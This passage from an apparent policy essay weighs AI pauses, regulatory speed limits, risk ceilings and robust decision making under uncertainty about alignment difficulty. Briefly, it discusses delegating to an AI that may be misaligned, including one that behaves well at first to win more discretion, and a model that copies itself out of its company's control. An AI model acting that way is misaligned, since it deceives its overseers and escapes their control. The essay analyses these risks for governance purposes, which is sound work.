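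In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is irreversible. In their model, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. A firm that keeps pace with safety research then gives up 2 percentage points of annual growth. Both firms are better off keeping pace together than racing if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 2 percent a year.

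At low risk the firms race, at high risk they develop no faster than safety research allows, and in between either outcome can be stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but a race remains possible even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their internal models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If alignment is hard, self-interest may be enough to restrain firms that know it is hard, but a firm that thinks it is easy will race.

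### Delays that developers can actually choose

No government or company can choose a verified worldwide pause on its own, but in November 2026 Anthropic chose something much smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the decision. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown.

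Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But delaying one company's training run doesn't stop its competitors, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

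Suppose that four years of delay lose 10 points, which is roughly right if 2.5 percent of people die each year. A three-day delay then loses about 0.02 points, so minimax regret recommends it over pressing on if it would rescue more than about 1 hard world in 5,000. This threshold is very low, which makes the three-day delay easy to defend. But if a full pause is also possible, the three-day delay has a largest regret of almost 60, practically the same as pressing on, while the full pause has a largest regret of 10. Judged by time alone, the three-day delay is a good decision only if nothing longer is available.

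The estimate in days leaves out other benefits. Better security could stop a rival from stealing the model, which would preserve the lead needed for a later pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that work makes the next model safer, the rescue chance could be higher than a few extra days would suggest.

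Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how developers build it. He thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while governments negotiate. It thinks development should resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

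This conditional pause is a new act, and it does well in the table that includes a reckless rival. Suppose it is worth as much as an ordinary pause in the easy and hard worlds, and 30 when the rival is reckless. The 30 is slightly less than the value of pressing on because we lose time before we resume.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Reckless rival | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
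| Pressing on | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Pausing regardless | 90 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 50 |
| Pausing, but resuming if the rival races | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Both rules now recommend the conditional pause, so they no longer disagree about the rival. The doubtful number is the payoff of 30, which requires us to detect the rival's race early, which Fudenberg and Koh show can be decisive, and to restart quickly, which would be difficult if investors had left as wolajacy predicts. If we resumed too late to have any chance of winning, the payoff would fall to −10, and the conditional pause would be no better than pausing regardless. Under maximin, the conditional pause is better than pressing on as long as its payoff against a reckless rival is above 0. Minimax regret recommends it over pressing on unless that payoff is below −20.

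## Rules for regulators that guarantee the best worst case

The conditional pause is a rule rather than a single act, because it states in advance what the government will do in each situation. Economists apply maximin to such rules. They suppose that a regulator announces a rule, firms respond in their own interest, and whatever the regulator doesn't know turns out as badly as possible. The best rule is the one whose worst result is least bad. The regulator is guaranteed to do at least that well as long as the model's assumptions hold.

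A regulator can also apply maximin to one unknown and keep probabilities or fixed limits for everything else. This rule is less extreme than applying maximin to single acts, but its guarantee covers only the chosen unknown. Economists have recently worked out such guarantees for what developers will learn, for how productive safety research is, and for whether an AI system shares its user's aims.

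### A quota when nobody knows what firms will learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a firm whose technology is either beneficial or harmful. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. The firm learns more as it develops the technology, keeps what it learns to itself, and decides at each point whether to go further. It can't undo what it has developed. At any probability of harm, it wants at least as much development as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would bear part of the damage. The regulator doesn't know whether the firm will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly, and can only tax or restrict the amount of development.

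A regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by combining a fixed charge for taking part with a hard quota on development. Because the charge is the same however far the firm goes, it doesn't affect when the firm stops. A firm that receives bad news will stop as soon as it wants to, and the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The quota limits development when the news is only mildly good, because the firm may then continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

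The standing table shows how mildly good news can do damage. Suppose the firm presses on whenever it thinks a hard world no more than 50 percent likely, whereas the government's threshold is 1/7. Both start at 60 percent, so a firm that learned nothing would pause of its own accord, which is worth 72. The government might conclude that it needs no rule. But suppose the firm runs a private test that lowers the probability to 50 percent in four cases out of five and reveals a hard world in the fifth. The firm then presses on four times out of five, and the expected value falls to

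0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52.

The test is sound, but society is worse off because the firm ran it. If a quota prevents the firm from pressing on, society gets at least 72 whatever the firm learns.

Other rules can do far worse. In one of the paper's examples, the firm's gains and losses grow in proportion to development, while society's extra losses from a harmful technology grow with the square of development. A single encouraging result at the start can then make the firm develop as far as it can. If nothing caps development, society's expected loss is unlimited. The same can happen more gradually during a long period without accidents, as each uneventful stage makes the firm more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. A tax proportional to development only raises the level of confidence the firm needs to continue. A tax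 that rises steeply enough protects society because it eventually makes stopping more attractive than continuing, and a hard quota is the limiting case of such a tax.

The regulator sets the quota at the level of development that maximizes the combined expected payoff of firm and regulator, given what both know at the start. The charge equals the firm's whole expected gain from developing up to the quota. The arrangement resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms may try out a product within set limits. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

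### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A fixed quota would restrict a technology forever, even if it proved safe. The 2024 paper therefore lets the quota change as the regulator learns, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also accounts for the passage of time. People learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects appear only after it has been in use for a while. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, and waiting delays the benefits.

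The regulator first works out the path it would follow if it ran the firm itself using only public information, then caps the firm at that path. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it. The cap rises faster or more slowly depending on the public evidence that comes in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the cap. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than it would by running the firm itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that outcome, and the cap does guarantee it. A firm that goes as fast as the cap allows does what the regulator would have done, while a firm that goes more slowly must have found a reason for caution. If that reason is good enough for a firm that is more willing to take risks, it is good enough for the regulator. The argument covers every way in which the firm might learn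 and every firm that is at least as willing as society to take risks.

Some other rules give the same guarantee, such as a cap combined with a charge on firms that stay below it. But once a firm is thinking of stopping, the regulator would rather drop the charge, because it discourages caution. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which another rule for the remaining period would be at least as good in every case and better in some. The second theorem in *Technology Speed Limits* shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. This matters for governments that can't bind their successors, because a firm has less reason to ignore a time-consistent rule in the hope that the government will abandon it.

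The proofs assume that development is irreversible, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that both start from the same probability of harm. Because of the last assumption, the rule still depends on *p*, which is disputed. With the standing payoffs and no further public evidence expected, a regulator who puts *p* at 20 percent should forbid pressing on, and one who puts it at 10 percent should allow it. The regulator uses maximin to handle ignorance about the firm, but still uses expected value to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

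In an extension of the model, safety research or new institutions can make a harmful technology beneficial while the regulator waits. This is similar to the rescue chance in the standing table, and the model assumes that the speed of this change is known.

### Promising both safety and speed

The main unknown in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is how much protection safety research provides. This amount measures how hard alignment is. A month of research removes much of the danger from later models if alignment is easy, and none if the problem is hopeless.

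Gan's regulator wants to make two promises before knowing how productive the research is. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI in a given month if it hasn't happened already. The second is a deadline for each level of capability, 12 months after it would arrive at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A developer could easily keep either promise alone, the first by never advancing or the second by never slowing down.

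Gan takes the main numbers, which are judgments rather than measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The project judges that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut that risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This is the "fitted" productivity, and Gan measures every other value against it. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total.

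The minimum productivity then follows in a few steps. Without any safety research, the hazard from merely operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. If a developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the whole task 17.2 months. (Returns diminish steeply, since 20 times the usual computing power makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast.) The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less productive, the task takes proportionally longer, and it no longer fits once productivity falls below

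17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value. Below that point no rule of any kind can keep both promises.

A regulator who can't rule out productivity close to zero therefore can't promise both. The same difficulty arose for single acts, where maximin produced a tie once the table included a world so hard that no act could solve alignment. Gan avoids the tie by requiring a lower limit on productivity, which amounts to assuming that alignment isn't hopeless.

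### Learning first, then replaying development

A productivity of at least 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building better models. Gan finds a plan that works at 0.69 or above. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the developer has four times as much. Keeping to the schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. Nobody knows whether any rule would succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

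If productivity is only 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, while Gan's formulas put the risk at full speed at about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent risk, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

The plan forgoes 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year figure is low only because services become so valuable later. Gan assumes that the developer complies and that computing power keeps growing throughout. Such growth is hard to believe of a company with no revenue unless a government or patient investors pay for it.

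With better evidence about productivity, the regulator could make the same promises with a much smaller loss of services. If it could rule out anything below the fitted value, the plan of this type with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning, and service to customers would continue afterwards. The loss would be 4.1 percent of five-year services. The risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent, because this plan has no safety margin.

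The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the risk at full speed. Gan also simulates a developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and then moves the freed computing power into safety. At the fitted productivity, this developer keeps both promises, but the risk is still 64.5 percent. Most of the safety in the learn-first plan therefore comes from doing the research early. A regulator who cares about the total risk would do better to limit it directly, and Gan notes that such a limit is subject to the same deadline arithmetic.

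Bostrom advised building the system quickly and pausing just before launching it. In Gan's scenario an early pause is better, because what researchers learn at the start protects every later model. A 12-month pause at the outset, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting the pause much later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, it is best to start the pause after about nine months, but the gain over starting at once is only 3 percentage points.

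The AI Futures Project has also proposed rules that fix how companies divide their computing power, such as minimum shares for safety research and for customers. These rules make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling does the reverse. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because slower development means more time spent with each dangerous model. Under the same assumption, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and developers would then pass more quickly through the later, more dangerous stages. That result doesn't hold if rapid progress is itself disproportionately dangerous.

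The two productivity limits depend less on the assumed risk than one might expect. Estimates from some forecasters and surveys of researchers fall between 5 and 25 percent, below the assumed 75 percent. If the ceiling is lowered in proportion to the risk, the limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the learn-first plan then gives up 43 percent of five-year services.

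### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Uncertainty about alignment also affects much smaller decisions, such as whether to let a particular AI system choose on someone's behalf. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that decides which patients receive a treatment. A successful treatment counts as 1, a harmful one as −1 and no treatment as 0. An aligned AI maximizes the total, and a misaligned AI minimizes it. The designer can fix the share of patients to be treated and limit how much the AI's data reveal about each patient.

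Strict maximin would exclude the AI, since a misaligned system could use any helpful information to do harm. Fudenberg and Liang therefore let the designer also give some weight to the best case, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion.

Suppose the treatment would help four patients in nine. If the AI has complete data and must treat four ninths of the patients, an aligned system scores 4/9 and a misaligned one scores −4/9. Treating fewer patients reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally, so the two remain the same size. Anyone who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the AI.

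Restricting the data gives better terms. Suppose the data can identify patients who are sure to benefit, but can't single out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The AI may treat one patient in six. An aligned system picks people who will benefit and scores 1/6. A misaligned system can do no worse than pick from a group in which a third benefit and two thirds suffer harm, so it scores

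1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18.

The designer now risks one unit for every three they might gain. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the arrangement is worth 1/36, compared with 0 for treating nobody and −1/9 for using complete data to treat four ninths of the patients.

The best restrictions limit what the AI can learn in only one direction. When a treatment usually fails, the AI should be free to learn who will clearly benefit but not who will clearly be harmed. When it usually succeeds, the reverse holds. Delegating to the AI is most worthwhile where the options would look almost equally good without it. In one example, the success rates in three age groups are 44, 70 and 10 percent. As the designer becomes more cautious, they withdraw the AI first from the 10 percent group, then from the 70 percent group, and finally from the 44 percent group.

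These results apply to a single decision and to systems that are either wholly aligned or wholly hostile. In a series of decisions, the designer could learn from the AI's record, but a misaligned system might behave well at first to gain more discretion.

### When the true value lies outside the assumed bounds

A guarantee covers only the cases in the model, and rules with similar guarantees can fail very differently outside it. A hard cap on development is fairly robust to mistakes about the firm. If the firm turns out to be more cautious than society, it may stop too early and forgo some benefits, but it can't go past the cap. A mistake about the starting probability is more serious. A regulator who puts *p* at 10 percent and allows pressing on believes the result will be worth at least 90. If the evidence justified 40 percent, the value could be as low as 60, whereas a pause would have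 been worth 78.

Restrictions on an AI's data fail if the system can infer more than its designer expects. If the medical AI could identify every patient who would be harmed, its worst score would be −1/6 instead of −1/18. The arrangement would then be worth −1/24 to the same designer, so the designer should have treated nobody. This weakness is awkward because the concern is about systems that find patterns people miss.

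The table below uses Gan's model to compare how two plans can fail. The first spends a year on safety research, then replays development with all its spare computing power devoted to safety. The second slows development whenever it would exceed the monthly ceiling. The first plan's figures at half and a quarter of the fitted productivity follow from Gan's formulas, and the rest are Gan's own.

| Productivity (fitted value = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk if developers learn first | Risk if they slow down at the ceiling | Delay from slowing down at the ceiling |
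|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 2% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| 1/2 | 94% | 22% | 88% | 33 months |
| 1/4 | 98% | 67% | 99% | 76 months |

At half the fitted productivity, the learn-first plan still meets the deadline but ends with a hazard almost four times the ceiling, though it leaves far less risk than full speed. Slowing down at the ceiling misses the deadline by 21 months and removes little of the risk. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, slowing down at the ceiling is slightly riskier than full speed, because a low monthly hazard that lasts for years adds up to more than a high one that ends soon. A regulator unsure of the lower limit on productivity should therefore prefer the learn-first plan, even though both plans meet the deadline and the ceiling at the fitted value.

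The learn-first plan also assumes that lessons from early models will still protect much stronger ones, which is what optimists and pessimists about alignment disagree about. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so it would break the ceiling even if the fitted productivity is right. Enforcing a ceiling also requires assessors who can measure the hazard every month, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

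A regulator can allow for values outside the bounds by assuming the worst there. Suppose it is 80 percent confident that productivity is at least 0.69 and that the rest of Gan's model is right. The learn-first plan then leaves a risk of at most 8 percent in those cases, and catastrophe might be certain in the others, so the total could be as high as

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100 ≈ 26 percent.

The regulator would have to be almost 98 percent confident to keep the total below 10 percent. That is a demanding standard for a quantity that, as Gan says, nobody has measured.

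## Robust decision making: testing policies over many futures

A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be can test a plan at many levels of productivity, see where it fails, and change it. Robust decision making is a systematic way to do this. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, use it to plan water supply, energy and coastal protection, where people often don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are.

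In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the assumptions that would make it fail. The usual procedure is to agree on a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that this can lead to gridlock if people dispute the forecast, and to overconfidence if they accept a wrong one.

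### How the method works

Analysts and decision makers first agree on the goals, the options and the uncertain factors. The analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how each option performs. The model only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions, so it doesn't need to predict the future. Next, the analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate an option's failures from its successes. They use those conditions to find improvements, then test the improved option in the same way. They repeat this until the decision makers settle on a policy whose remaining weaknesses they can accept.

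In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND analysts began helping the agency revisit the plan, and they tested it in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. By that standard, it failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

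The analysts varied six factors and found that the plan's costs were high only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

The analysts then tested a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and dry-year water storage. That version failed in 25 futures. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. These counts come from the model, so they don't show how well the plan has worked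 in practice.

A second study shows how much one fixed assumption can matter. In 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. The RAND team varied this assumption and 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee would save money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Congress renewed it. An analysis of an AI pause could go wrong in the same way if it assumed that rivals would never race, or that the pause would certainly end.

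### Nine futures for pausing and pressing on

The standing table fixes the rescue chance at two thirds. Suppose the government instead considers three probabilities of a hard world (*p* = 5, 20 and 50 percent) and three rescue chances (*s* = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), which gives nine futures. In each, pressing on has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*), and pausing has 90(1 − *p*) + 90*ps*. The last two columns show how far each act falls short of the better one.

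| Probability of a hard world | Rescue chance | Pressing on | Pausing | Shortfall, pressing on | Shortfall, pausing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.1 | 95 | 85.95 | 0 | 9.05 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 95 | 87.75 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 95 | 89.55 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 80 | 73.8 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 80 | 81 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 80 | 88.2 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50 | 49.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
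| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 50 | 85.5 | 35.5 | 0 |

Pausing is the worse act in five of the nine futures, but by at most about 9 points, while pressing on is worse in the other four by up to 35.5 points. If the government accepts any act within 10 points of the best one, pausing is acceptable in all nine futures and pressing on in seven.

Pressing on fails only when a hard world is fairly likely and a pause has a reasonable chance of working. Its shortfall is *p*(10 + 90*s*) − 10, which exceeds the tolerance of 10 when *p* is above 20/(10 + 90*s*). This threshold is 22 percent for a rescue chance of 0.9 and 36 percent for a rescue chance of 0.5. For a rescue chance of 0.1, pressing on stays within the tolerance even if the world is certain to be hard, because a pause would then save only 9 points.

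The result for pausing depends on the assumed loss from delay. Because the delay loses only 10 points in this example, a pause can never fall more than 10 points short, so it would be acceptable in any future the government added. If the delay lost 20 points, pausing would be acceptable in five of the nine futures and pressing on in eight. The loss from delay should therefore be treated as one of the uncertain factors.

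The next step is to redesign the policies. Suppose the government presses on but has its systems assessed regularly, and pauses if an assessment finds danger. Assume that the assessments never raise a false alarm, that they miss the danger in three hard worlds out of ten, and that their warnings come early enough for a pause to have its usual chance of working. This policy is the best of the three in seven of the nine futures, and its largest shortfall is about 7 points, so it is acceptable in all nine.

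However, if the assessments miss the danger in eight out of ten hard worlds, the policy falls short by 13 and 27 points in the two futures where pressing on also fails. It stays within the tolerance in every future only if the miss rate is below about 37 percent. Since nobody knows the real miss rate, another round of testing would have to vary it, along with the time between a warning and the point when it is too late to pause.

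### How this differs from minimax regret

The shortfalls in the table are regrets, and analysts who use robust decision making often measure performance by regret. They usually count the futures in which an act's regret stays within a tolerance. Minimax regret, by contrast, compares only the acts' largest regrets, so one extreme future can determine the choice.

With a tolerance of 10, minimax regret and the count of acceptable futures both favour a pause across the nine futures. With a tolerance of 5, pausing is acceptable in five futures and pressing on in six, so the count favours pressing on, while minimax regret still favours a pause. The two approaches also disagree if the delay loses 20 points. Pressing on is then acceptable in more futures, but minimax regret favours a pause because the largest regret is 18.6 for pausing and 26 for pressing on.

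A count of futures treats a policy that misses the tolerance by 1 point the same as one that misses it by 25. This matters more for a government facing a risk of human extinction than for a water supplier that can recover from an expensive decade. A government that uses the count should also look at the size of the failures.

Minimax regret also chooses from a fixed list of acts, whereas robust decision making is partly a way to find better ones. Most of the improvement in the water plan came from the rule for changing course, and the policy that pauses after a warning includes the same kind of rule. That policy resembles a speed limit that changes with the evidence, except that the analysts choose the trigger by looking for futures in which the policy fails.

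### The case for robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing a policy that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice for situations where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, give robust satisficing a qualified defence. They begin with someone who can't justify a single probability but maximises expected value using a best guess. The chosen act may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Rules that use only the most pessimistic probability have the opposite fault, because they leave out more moderate estimates. Under such a rule, one new member with a high estimate could make the committee that disagreed about *p* choose a pause, whereas robust satisficing takes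 every member's estimate into account.

That explains why a policy should do well under many probabilities, but not why the test should be "good enough". An older rule, the domain criterion, counts the cases in which each act is best. By that rule, pressing on would win, because it is best in five of the nine futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the domain criterion to an election in which people vote only for their favourite candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the government divides pressing on into two almost identical programmes, one of which is best in three futures and the other in two. Pausing, which is best in four, would now win, although nothing important has changed. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Both programmes would be acceptable wherever pressing on was, so neither would take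 votes from the other.

The argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" doesn't depend on which options are available, but a standard based on regret does. Before the government added the policy of pausing after a warning, pressing on was acceptable in seven futures. In the future with a 20 percent probability of a hard world and a rescue chance of 0.9, the new policy, with a miss rate of three in ten, does well enough to raise the shortfall of pressing on from 8.2 to 11.3. Pressing on is then acceptable in only six futures. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold.

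They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better. Climate change that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. In the future with a 50 percent probability of a hard world and a rescue chance of 0.1, both acts meet the regret standard because neither is much better than the other. Yet pausing carries a 45 percent risk of catastrophe, and pressing on a 50 percent risk. If the government instead required an expected value of at least 60, neither act would qualify in that future. Pausing would meet this threshold in eight of the nine futures and pressing on in six. But if the threshold were 90, pausing would never meet it, and pressing on would meet it in three.

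The defence has limits. A satisfactory policy might be worse in every respect than another satisfactory policy, so the government still needs to rule out dominated options. Voting methods that don't need a threshold might also be better than approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion about whether robust satisficing is the right norm.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends methods like robust decision making on practical grounds. Maximising expected value could be the correct standard for judging decisions but a poor procedure for making them. A detailed probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem is expensive, many consultants would refuse to build one, and the extra detail may make its predictions worse. This argument is plausible for institutions that make many similar decisions and can see how they turn out. But Mogensen and Thorstad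 point out that nobody has yet observed the long-run results of using robust satisficing for long-term policy. With superintelligence, there might also be no chance to learn from a mistake.

### Whether the choice of futures hides a probability

The main objection is that counting futures relies on the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. Saying that a policy succeeds in most futures means little unless the futures are weighted, and a simple count weights them equally. Mogensen and Thorstad note that three early advocates of robustness recognized this in 1972. The advocates' rule was equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely, then giving satisfactory outcomes a value of 1 and all others 0.

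In the example, equal weights give an average probability of a hard world of 25 percent and an average rescue chance of one half. Someone who believed those averages and thought the two were unrelated would still pause, because the break-even probability at that rescue chance is 18 percent. If 1 percent replaces the 50 percent in the list, both acts are acceptable in all nine futures with a tolerance of 10. With a tolerance of 5, pressing on is acceptable in eight futures and pausing in two.

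Adding futures can change the result too. If the government keeps the original nine and adds nine in which delay loses 20 points, pressing on is acceptable in 15 of the 18 and pausing in 14. If it then adds nine more in which delay loses 5 points, pausing is acceptable in 23 of the 27 and pressing on in 21. An analyst could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing which futures to include.

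Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for cases in which the list contains probability estimates, not possible events. If the evidence supports only a range, no estimate in that range is the true one, so the weight on an estimate is not the probability that it is true. In the same way, a committee member's share of the vote is not the probability that the member is right. The reply could apply to the nine futures, since they are combinations of probabilities. But Mogensen and Thorstad add that advocates of robust decision making often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a true value. And if the futures are possible courses of events, exactly one will happen, which makes the objection "harder to evade".

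Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the weights need not be beliefs. The count still depends on the weights, and the reply gives no reason to prefer equal weights to others.

It is better to use the tests without letting the count of futures decide the policy. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs but does not determine the best strategy. The boundary between the futures that favour a pause and those that favour pressing on does not depend on how many of each the analyst lists. In the example, that boundary is the break-even probability for each rescue chance, so with two acts and two unknowns the method adds nothing to the simpler calculation. It is more useful when a dozen factors interact and nobody can work out the boundary by hand. People must still judge which side of the boundary they are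 probably on.

### Proposals for AI and the search for no-regrets measures

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for alignment difficulty. Gan carries out part of one by comparing safety plans at several levels of research productivity and showing where each plan fails. A full analysis would also vary the chance of rescue, rivals' behavior, the loss from delay and the reliability of safety tests, then use the failures to design better policies.

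Lempert (2025), the method's best-known advocate, argues more generally in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions at a time when surprises are certain. He thinks experts should instead work with the public and decision makers to find robust solutions, using several models.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes applying robust decision making to the policies in which AI companies say what they will do if their models become dangerous. These policies contain clear triggers for stronger safeguards, but they mostly assume that prevention will work, and each covers only one company. For example, they have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself.

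Mengesha would have a public authority maintain a registry of such scenarios. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They could do this even if they disagreed about the probabilities. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their plans required it. This would help because a company under competitive pressure may ignore a warning, which is a weakness of any policy that relies on pausing after one.

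Other proposals seek measures useful in almost any future. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for regulation that remains robust across several plausible paths for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments build technical expertise, evaluate AI systems, track trends and set up forums for international coordination, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They also suggest triggers for revising plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, so they would provide little evidence about how hard it is to align.

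In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met at the US Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) defines these as steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. Its policy options include independent testing of AI systems, war games, channels for companies to report incidents, and a government centre to coordinate the response to AI risks. The participants did not necessarily endorse every option.

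A measure is strictly "no-regret" only if no alternative would have been better in any future, and few measures that cost money meet that standard. Suppose better testing cuts the miss rate from eight hard worlds in ten to three, but takes 1 point off the outcome in every future. If a hard world is 5 percent likely and the rescue chance is 0.1, the government loses about 0.8 points by adopting it. If those figures are 50 percent and 0.9, the government gains about 19 points. Better testing is more accurately called "low-regret", which is still a strong argument for it.

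A government could adopt all of these measures and still have to decide whether to pause or to continue until a warning comes. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that every precaution does little harm. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research in ways that nobody can measure. They add that if preparing too little always seems more harmful than preparing too much, the same reasoning can justify almost any spending on precautions.

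## The charge that tiny probabilities of catastrophe decide everything

The worry that the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution has a simple source in the break-even formula, *p*\* = *c*/(*c* + *b*). In the standing table a pause loses 10 points (*c*) or saves 60 (*b*), which gives a threshold of 1/7. Now suppose we count everyone who might ever live. The delay still loses 10 points, but humanity's whole future is worth 15 million, so a pause with a two-in-three chance of rescuing it saves ten million. The threshold becomes

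*p*\* = 10/(10 + 10,000,000) ≈ 1 in a million.

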